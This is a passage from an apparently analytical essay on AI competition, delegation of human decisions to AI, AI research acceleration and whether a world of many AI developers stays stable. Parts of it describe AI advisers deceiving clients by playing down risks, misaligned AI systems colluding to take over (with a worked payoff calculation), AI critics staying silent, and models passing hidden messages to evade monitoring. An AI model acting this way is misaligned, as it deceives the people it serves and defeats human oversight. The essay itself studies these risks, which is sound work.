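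Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Artificial Analysis' index, and both accepted outside scrutiny that takes up staff time and could embarrass them. This is evidence against the simple view that competition steadily erodes safety. OpenAI may even have acted because Anthropic went first, to compete for a good reputation. But both had just signed an accord that called for outside evaluators, so the order of events is weak evidence for that explanation. The accord can't fully explain Anthropic's decision, because the company's policy had included plans for outside review since February.

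Competition still affects what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. Redacting it is a sensible precaution if faster rivals are dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial secret would do the same.

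The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, commits its signers to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Google's reasons may have been political. Signing would have required so little of Google that fear of losing the race is a poor explanation, and a general dislike of voluntary promises doesn't explain its absence either, because it had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

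### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful record would show, for every major model, when it was ready for testing, when outsiders got access, how many hours of work and how much computing the tests used, which problems remained at release, and whether the company had moved the release date. Researchers could then compare this record with rivals' releases.

Suppose a company usually tests a model for eight weeks but cuts this to three when a rival has just released a better one. If it gives similar models the full eight weeks when rivals are quieter, competition is the likely reason. If testing also shrinks whenever money or computing power is short, cost is probably part of the reason. If every company in one country relaxes its rules after a change of government while companies elsewhere don't, politics is the better explanation. A company that has changed its beliefs about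 the risks should be able to point to the test results that changed them, and should sometimes become stricter.

Anthropic's policy may produce some evidence of competition affecting safety decisions. If the company decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, its risk report must compare its models and precautions with theirs. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A series of such reports would show when rivals' behaviour affected a decision, unless Anthropic redacted those passages.

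A large lead would provide another test. If competition is the main thing that stops a developer from slowing down, the developer should slow down when it knows it is many months ahead. If it doesn't, either it has other reasons to move fast or it doubts the lead will last.

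## Whether competition makes people hand over decisions

In the gradual scenarios, what deployers do with the AI they buy matters more than whether developers weaken their safety rules. Companies and governments let AI make more and more of their decisions because those that insist on human judgment lose to those that don't, as in Critch's Production Web and the account by Kulveit and colleagues. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that this pressure is strong for small, fast decisions and weak for the most important ones.

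### Tactics and strategy

Drexler accepts that people have to delegate when speed decides who wins. Anyone who tries to guide a missile by hand or out-trade software that reacts in milliseconds will lose. He calls such decisions tactical. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and it is often unclear what would count as success.

An AI that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a leader choose. The leader then gets most of the benefit of the AI's judgment and gives up only the time it takes to choose. If a company spends two weeks a year choosing between strategies its AI proposed, it loses at most 4% of the year, even if all other work stops during those weeks.

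Leaders can choose a strategy slowly and still respond quickly. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler says that a leader facing a real surprise could scan the AI's options and make a gut choice, or could already have approved a strategy that allows great flexibility in emergencies. He thinks that as leaders hand higher-level decisions to AI, the risks grow and the benefits shrink, so he expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

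This works only if the AI isn't steering the leader towards one option, and Drexler proposes a way to prevent that. Suppose a plan would earn a client 100. The client has a 30% chance of accepting it if the AI describes it honestly, and a 90% chance if the AI plays down the risks. An AI trained to maximize the expected result scores 30 for honesty and 90 for deception. If its developers instead score the plan on how well it would work once the client had accepted it, the AI gets 100 either way and gains nothing by deceiving. Drexler concedes that competition for customers may still favour appealing advice.

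### Where the argument is weakest

Many small decisions can add up to a strategy that nobody chose. Suppose a retailer's AI makes 2,000 decisions a day about prices, suppliers and staffing. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 21 people working full time, so the retailer reviews only its annual plan. After a few years it may have dropped its local suppliers and stopped training buyers, although no executive decided to do either. The executives still make choices, but the AI's earlier decisions limit their options. Drexler points out that leaders can revise a long-term strategy when circumstances change. To do so, they have to notice the drift while the alternatives still exist.

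Leaders also need to be able to tell a good option from a bad one. In Drexler's example, a leader in a hurry picks from an AI's list of "presumably excellent options". If the leader can't check them, the AI has made the important decision by choosing what to list. The independent AI critics Drexler describes could help leaders check the options.

The third weakness is that a rival may skip review. Two weeks of deliberation matters little if everyone sets strategy once a year, but it is a serious disadvantage if a rival's AI changes its strategy every day. Drexler thinks that events requiring superhumanly fast changes of strategy will be rare, especially for leaders with excellent advice. That seems reasonable for accidents and natural disasters, but an opponent might create such events on purpose. The heavily resourced defences he proposes would give people more time to think. A dominant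 power or a broad coalition could build them, but the main rivals in a multipolar world couldn't count on having the necessary resource advantage over one another.

### Delegation that people can reverse

The gradual scenarios depend on delegation that people can't reverse, so even very widespread delegation wouldn't prove them right. A company that can take a decision back from AI next week has lost little. To take a decision back, people have to notice that something is wrong, have the authority to change it, and have the staff and skills to do the work themselves. They also have to be able to withstand the delay while their rivals carry on.

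Reversing the delegation doesn't reverse its results. A hospital can stop letting an AI set drug doses, but it can't undo a fatal overdose.

### Code review inside a company

The best evidence comes from software, where companies keep records of who wrote each change and who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

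The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold. They couldn't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

Reviewers couldn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company let AI do much of the checking:

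| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total and still fell behind. If there were 100 pull requests at first and 310 at the end, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

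None of this had an obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their measures miss many defects and outages, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. A flaw that nobody looks for may also take a long time to cause a reversal.

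The company could still take back this delegation, because it has its reviewers and sets its own rules, but doing so would now be difficult. To get human comments on 39% of pull requests again, reviewers would have to comment on almost twice as many as they do now, or the company would have to cut its output by about 46%. A company with close rivals would find either hard to accept. The study therefore measures reversible delegation, but it also shows that delegation can quickly become harder to reverse.

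The study doesn't show that competition caused the delegation. The pressure came from an executive's target, and the researchers didn't examine whether rivals had prompted that target.

### Other workplaces

Open-source software suggests that people hand over decisions even without competition. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, who have no market share to lose. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without any explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. These outsiders got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, the opposite of the pattern for changes written without AI.

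Overload is a simpler explanation. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common. People with too much to check will check less, whether or not they have competitors. Competition probably matters more once people are overloaded, because it stops them from solving the problem by slowing down.

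Frontier developers face intense competition, yet people still do a lot of their work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This fits Drexler's view that people can guide AI research without carrying out every step. But the figure gives equal weight to a developer who types one instruction and one who designs the whole change. More importantly, DeepMind wasn't giving up speed to keep people involved, because the AI still needed them, so the figure doesn't show whether DeepMind would keep them once they only slowed the work down. For now the delegation looks easy to reverse, since the people who would have to take over are already involved.

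Broader evidence on companies is less detailed. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies in four industry groups. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The working group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

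Supervisors may get worse at supervising, however. EconoTimes also describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. If so, reversible delegation could become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. The working group's findings describe what workers do now, but don't show whether they could still do the work they did before. Researchers could test this by asking workers to take a task back after one, two and five years of automation and measuring how well they do it.

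### Users who hand over their own judgment

People also let AI make personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used other Claude models to find conversations in which Claude might be giving users false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments, or making personal decisions for them. In some, Claude wrote complete messages to a romantic partner and told the user when to send them.

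Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

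The risk may be growing. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the share with a moderate or severe risk rose but stayed below 10%. It rose within the riskiest topics too, so a change in what people discuss can't be the whole explanation. But different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell.

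Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that competes for users has a reason to offer an AI that takes over their judgment. This is close to what Drexler feared. The ratings are the study's most useful evidence about competition, but they measure what users like and don't show that any developer acted on this incentive.

Most of this delegation is reversible, since a user can stop asking Claude and talk to a friend. Some users changed their minds and said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. But most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them, and people who don't notice a problem won't reverse it. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes its subject from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone can regain their judgment and still have no say in how a company or government uses AI.

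### Delegation in war

Defensive missiles are one of Drexler's examples of tactical decisions that favour machines. Such decisions can still go wrong, as they did with an American Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Patriot's computer, which ran conventional software rather than modern AI, misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the computer and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

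The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A human formally decided to fire on the Tornado, but had little time or training to question the computer.

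The Army could reverse the delegation by changing its procedures and training, but it didn't do so fast enough to prevent another accident. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. If a nuclear power made the same kind of mistake with its main forces, it might not have time to correct the procedure before the other side responded.

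## Whether a world of many AI powers lasts

Companies also delegate AI research to AI, which could upset the rough balance between developers. If AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals', a small lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage. The balance could also end without any developer pulling ahead, if AI systems meant to check one another began to act together.

### How a three-month lead grows

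Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and both advance at the normal pace. The leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to double the leader's pace. The lead grows by one month of normal progress every month and reaches 15 months after a year. If capability doubles with every six months of normal progress, the leader's AI goes from 1.4 times as capable as its rival's to 5.7 times.

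This assumes the rival never gets the same help. If the rival's own AI reaches the same level three months later and doubles the rival's pace too, the lead stops growing at six months of normal progress. The rival still reaches each milestone three calendar months after the leader, but the leader now gets twice as much done in those three months.

Rivals can also copy the leader's methods by reading its papers, hiring its staff or stealing its code. If they close 20% of the gap each month this way, the lead levels off at five months of normal progress, because the rivals then copy as much each month as the leader adds. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

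Computing power also limits the leader, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Methods then improve in proportion to the square root of researchers' productivity, so if AI makes researchers four times as productive, methods improve only twice as fast. Developers also make progress by training each new model with more computing power. If better methods and more computing power normally contribute equally, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast.

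| Case | Lead after a year, in months of normal progress | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 3 | 1.4 times |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 15 | 5.7 times |
| The rival doubles its pace three months later | 6 | 2 times |
| Only the leader doubles, and rivals copy 10% of the gap a month | 8 | 2.5 times |
| Only the leader doubles, and rivals copy 20% of the gap a month | 4.9 | 1.8 times |
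| Computing limits the leader to 1.5 times the normal pace | 9 | 2.8 times |

### Whether a leader is already speeding up

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the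 80% figure, so outsiders can't check it.

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

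Both statements could be true, since AI can be very useful in parts of the research without greatly speeding up the whole, and Google released more models between the report and the interview. Google also had different incentives each time. A developer that reports a significant acceleration in a safety report may have to add safeguards, while claiming one in an interview about fast releases is good publicity.

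If Anthropic had doubled its pace and Google had not, Anthropic's lead should be growing. Public models don't show this yet, since Google's best score on Artificial Analysis' index in November was only four points below Anthropic's. But public models may be a poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also says its redactions protect information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks rivals could still copy something valuable.

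Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a less worrying explanation for some of the recent progress. It finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. A new method like this spreads to every lab and needn't lead to further acceleration. But much of METR's comparison period comes after the first reasoning models, so their arrival doesn't easily explain the later doubling.

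Benchmarks may also be a poor measure of automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes directly measuring how much AI research is automated and whether human oversight keeps up.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. In the simple model, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve three times as fast, which requires researchers to be nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly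 overstates the true gain in productivity.

If the gains keep compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. In a slightly slower extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is perhaps close to fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes Todd, accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Researchers have underestimated the pace before. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A slower process would give rivals more time to copy the leader's discoveries.

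### What decides between one power and many

A lead matters most if the leader can use it to stop everyone else. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for AI systems that seek power. They assume that the first such system can permanently disable any rival that hasn't yet built a defence. In their simplest model, a single power results when

attack time < lag + defence time

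The lag is how far the second system is behind the first. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes six days and a defence takes three, the first system almost certainly wins, because it can finish its attack long before the second system's defence is ready on day 63. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes three, the second system's defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty about these last three times, the chance that a single power emerges is about 0.3%.

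The length of takeoff doesn't appear in this formula because both systems have to go through it, but Bostrom thought changes in pace during takeoff matter. In his example, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and its closest rival is six months behind. If progress is slow for nine months and then very fast for three, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast part.

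Bostrom's worry can fit into the formula, because more advanced AI should need less time to attack or defend. Suppose an attack takes 10 months, a defence takes 4 and the lag is 3. Both systems survive, because 10 is more than 4 + 3. If better AI makes attack and defence ten times as fast, an attack takes 1 month and a defence 0.4. The leader then wins with the same three-month lead, because 1 is less than 0.4 + 3. Faster research can therefore end the balance even if every developer speeds up equally.

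A single power is less likely to take over when there are more rivals. The gap between each developer and the next tends to be smaller, and an attacker has to divide its resources and defeat everyone. If it had an independent 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would have a 59% chance of defeating them all. Having more rivals offers less protection if they all run similar software.

Whether attack is faster than defence may depend on how much both sides invest. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. A defender with the resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws is much safer, so giving defenders a head start, as Drexler proposes, could make a balance more stable.

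An AI system might also choose not to attack. It could lose trade or face retaliation if the attack failed, and a system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself, because another may be about to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want nearly the opposite for states, whose threats of sabotage work only if each can see what the other is building. The proposals differ mainly because information helps rivals that can make and keep agreements, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems can't. In their model, Fearon's commitment problem means that a weaker system gains nothing by making concessions, since the leader can accept them and attack anyway.

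The most doubtful assumption is that one attack could permanently disable a rival. That may be reasonable for two programs trying to hack each other, but states have armies, nuclear weapons and data centres in many places. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't describe well. If no decisive attack is possible, the attack time is in effect infinite, and a balance can last no matter how far ahead the leader is.

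### Whether AI systems would act together

The formula treats AI systems as rivals, but they might prefer to cooperate with each other against people. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this, because collusion is fragile when AI systems differ in their goals, information and history. Suppose one system proposes a design and ten others look for faults in it. A dangerous design would get past people only if all ten critics stayed silent. A critic trained only to find faults gains nothing by staying silent. If it doesn't know what the other critics have noticed, it can't be sure they will stay silent too. And if the systems have never dealt with one another and don't expect to again, they can't build trust or punish a critic that reports a fault.

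Repeated dealings also let Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep each other from racing, so a condition that helps companies cooperate on safety could help AI systems collude. Drexler's conditions are easiest to meet for a service that answers one question and then stops, and harder to meet for agents that work together for weeks, remember earlier jobs and send one another messages. The conditions also fail if all ten critics are copies of one model.

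Different goals may not stop AI systems from colluding, either. Two misaligned systems can want different things and still both be better off if people can't stop them. Suppose each expects a payoff of 10 if it keeps working for people. Together they have a 60% chance of taking over and splitting a prize of 100 equally, and they get nothing if they fail. Each system's expected payoff from joining the plot is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so both join. The Chinese and American AIs in *AI 2027* make a deal of this kind.

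The alliance still depends on the weaker system trusting its partner. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner will take everything after they win, joining is worth only 0.6 × 50 × 0.2 = 6. Reporting the plot is then the better choice, provided the weaker system trusts people to let it keep its 10.

The conditions for peace among AI systems are much the same as those for collusion. Systems that can't make binding agreements are more likely to fight, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect, but also more likely to betray a conspiracy. Being able to prove to one another what they will do, for example by inspecting each other's code, would let them avoid wars but also plot more safely. The systems in *AI 2027* make their agreement binding by building a joint successor, which leaves a single AI in charge.

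Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- In miscoordination, the agents want the same result but don't manage to fit their actions together, as when two self-driving cars swerve the same way to avoid each other.
- In conflict, the agents have different goals and fail to cooperate, even though they might all gain by cooperating.
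- In collusion, the agents do cooperate, but people don't want them to.

Collusion is the most direct way for many AI systems to become a single power. Conflict can also produce a single power if one side wins outright. Miscoordination usually wouldn't, though it could cause serious accidents. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, letting agents talk freely helps them avoid crashes and settle disputes, but also lets them collude.

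In experiments, AI systems that set prices have learned to keep them above the competitive level without anyone telling them to. Language models have also passed hidden messages to one another in some tests. These results show that AI systems can collude without a human plan, and that reading their messages may not reveal the collusion. They are much weaker evidence about a joint takeover. Sellers that keep prices high can see and punish a price cut within days, whereas partners in a takeover would have to trust each other when each had the most to gain from betrayal.

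## Whether many developers are safer than one

A balance among many AI powers could last and still be more dangerous than a world with one developer. Spreading advanced AI more widely makes it harder for anyone to seize control, but easier for someone to do great harm. Solving alignment would not remove either danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats new destructive technologies and takeover by people as challenges separate from takeover by AI.

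### The case for many

*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam 2026) contrasts two ideas of a safe world. In the first, trustworthy people build a single, perfectly designed superintelligence before anyone else does. In the second, almost everyone has powerful AI, and people are safe because they can check one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious uses in the second world. But he argues that overconcentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who want a single AI.

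Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a fairly ordinary way that AI could concentrate power, in which company executives or officials demand exclusive access to the best systems on grounds of security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. If other developers had comparable systems, the person's opponents could use those to resist. A world with several such developers would also be closer to the present one, in which no country earns more than a quarter of global income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

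The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organization's mistakes could affect everyone. The organization might permanently build its own values into the AI. Ruthless people would compete to run the organization, and attackers would have one very attractive target. Fewer people would also try to make the AI misbehave, so a deceptive system would be more likely to fool its developers. When companies release models today, the public often finds problems that their testers missed.

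The point about testing is an argument for wide access. A single developer could provide that by letting millions of people test its model, and having ten developers wouldn't help if none of them allowed outside testing. The other points do depend on having several independent developers.

### The case against

One of Naam's readers replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's historical evidence is weaker for technologies like these, because the printing press and the internet spread widely without giving ordinary users a realistic way to kill millions of people.

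A second problem, familiar from the race models, is that a larger group of developers is more likely to include a reckless one.

The third problem is that many developers are harder to stop than one. A lone developer that discovers its next model is too dangerous can end the danger by stopping, but if it is one of 20, the other 19 can continue. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, therefore want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI everywhere if they decide to.

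*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could help many parties reach such agreements without a central authority. Personal AI assistants would look for and negotiate deals. If each party could read part of the code of the other's assistant, it could check in advance that the other would honor the deal. But the same openness would make it safer for AI systems to collude.

### Attack, defence and the number of users

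In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed making widespread AI safer by investing heavily in defensive technology, an approach he calls defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher think many people have something like it in mind when they picture a good future with AI. They doubt it would be enough, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

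A simple calculation shows how much depends on the defences. Suppose a model can guide its users through making a dangerous virus. If each of *n* users has a chance *a* of trying in a given year, and a fraction *f* of attempts get past the defences, then

chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − *a* × *f*)^*n*

Suppose one user in 10,000 attempts a biological attack each year. Without defences, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 0.1% with ten users and 63% with 10,000. If screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early stops 99% of attempts, the chance with 10,000 users falls to 1%, but with a million users it is 63% again. To bring it back to 1%, defenders would have to stop all but one in 10,000 attempts.

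That standard is very hard to meet in biology. A new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a virus spreads by itself. Computers are easier to defend, because a fix can reach millions of machines in days and because software, unlike the human body, can be redesigned, sometimes with proof that a type of attack won't work. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Each program can reach only the parts of the computer it has explicit permission to use, and mathematical proofs show that this isolation holds. On a drone, a hacker who took over the camera software still couldn't reach the flight controls. Vehicles protected by seL4 have withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

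The two sides of this debate often count different groups. The risk of misuse depends on how many people can use a dangerous model without restrictions, which could be millions. A few dozen organizations might be enough to resist a would-be ruler. A world could therefore have dozens of frontier developers that all refuse to help the public design viruses. This arrangement works only if every developer keeps its model secure, and Naam might find it too restrictive because he wants almost everyone to have powerful AI.

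### Many developers by default

Barnett and Scher call the many-developer world that is likely to arise by default "Light-Touch". Company boards and chief executives decide what to build, and the US government mostly stays out, though it may help them protect their models from theft. Barnett and Scher compare this with three other scenarios. In a US National Project, the government races to gain control of AI worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down as they would under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In Off Switch and Halt, countries agree to stop frontier development until they know how to continue safely. Their ratings of the risks are:

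| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

By these ratings, many private developers pose a higher risk of misuse than one national project, but a lower risk of war and lasting tyranny. Barnett and Scher still call the Light-Touch scenario extremely unsafe, mainly because neither scenario keeps AI under control. They also doubt that Light-Touch would spread power very widely, since AI could cause enormous inequality even with several developers, and someone seeking power could still use extortion.

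Barnett and Scher see three ways in which the Light-Touch scenario might end without disaster. One actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage and take control of everyone else's AI, which would make the world unipolar. Defensive technology could become good enough to make hostile AI harmless. Or countries could agree to monitor one another and raise AI capabilities slowly together. They think all three require alignment to be fairly easy. They object to the third in particular because scientists understand AI too poorly to write a rule that allows progress but forbids misaligned systems.

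### Many developers by agreement

The third ending is close to Plan A, the scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay its arrival from about 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

AI Futures Project prefers this to having one careful developer win the race, because it doesn't expect the leader to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Even if the leader's AIs were aligned, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and those AIs would be offering the group ways to take over.

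The agreement begins with the companies that make advanced chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that these are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. The two governments order the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They find existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy electricity use, which AI Futures Project estimates would locate 98.5% of these chips.

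Making AI research public is meant to remove much of the reason to race. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a rule that would let everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. As in Gan's model, a company that has to publish its discoveries at once gains little by making them first. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares this rule with publishing only part of the research, keeping algorithms secret, and banning large-scale AI research. Secrecy would keep algorithms from spreading, but the public couldn't judge a company's argument that its model is safe.

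Open research makes algorithms very hard to control, so the plan steers companies to improve their models mainly by adding computing power, which governments can count and switch off. Some readers replied that someone might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, counting chips would no longer be enough, and open research would make the algorithm easier to copy.

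### Mutually assured compute destruction

A government that left the agreement could start racing again with far more computing power than it had in 2029. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this stockpile could cause a very fast intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. Whether the agreement is worth this risk depends on how dangerous the world would be without it.

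As an invented example, suppose the deal is as likely to break as to hold. An optimist puts the chance of extinction at 10% without a deal, 5% with a deal that holds and 60% with one that breaks. For the optimist, signing raises the risk from 10% to 32.5%. A pessimist who puts these chances at 90%, 5% and 95% should sign, because signing lowers the risk from 90% to 50%.

The plan addresses the risk of a broken deal through mutually assured compute destruction, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its own data centres in Canada. Each country could disable the other's computing power if it caught the other cheating, but it should expect to lose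 its own in return. If this made a broken deal no worse than never having had one, the optimist's risk with the deal would be 7.5%, and signing would make sense for both people.

Unlike Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Plan A has countries deliberately build their data centres where they are easy to destroy. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability. It also points out that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests, and that Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would use their place in the chip industry to bargain.

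### What could break the agreement

AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, according to the same critique. That is about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

In most of the failures AI Futures Project imagines, the monitoring works but people don't act on what it finds. Regulators might defer too much to the companies they oversee, or officials might approve a company's safety case because they want the project to succeed. A leader might decide it is time to race ahead and dare the rest of the world to respond. A secret project could also use chips that inspectors didn't find, although AI Futures Project expects such a project to progress slowly.

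Smaller violations may be harder to handle. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo explained that each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they do. Suppose Chinese inspectors think an American company has trained a model slightly beyond the agreed limit, and the American regulator disagrees. China won't want to lose all its own data centres over a slight excess, so its threat to destroy American ones isn't believable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has almost no procedure for settling such disputes. This seems to be the most serious gap in the plan, because a series of small violations could end the agreement without justifying the one punishment the plan describes in detail.

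A collapse would also leave more competitors. With all research public, dozens of companies might be able to build a superintelligence, compared with a handful now. In the discussion under that essay, a defender of the plan replied that abuses such as mass surveillance would be less likely than under the alternatives, because there would be more frontier companies and countries and the public could see how they train and regulate AI. That is a good argument about power grabs, but it doesn't show that a renewed race would be any safer.

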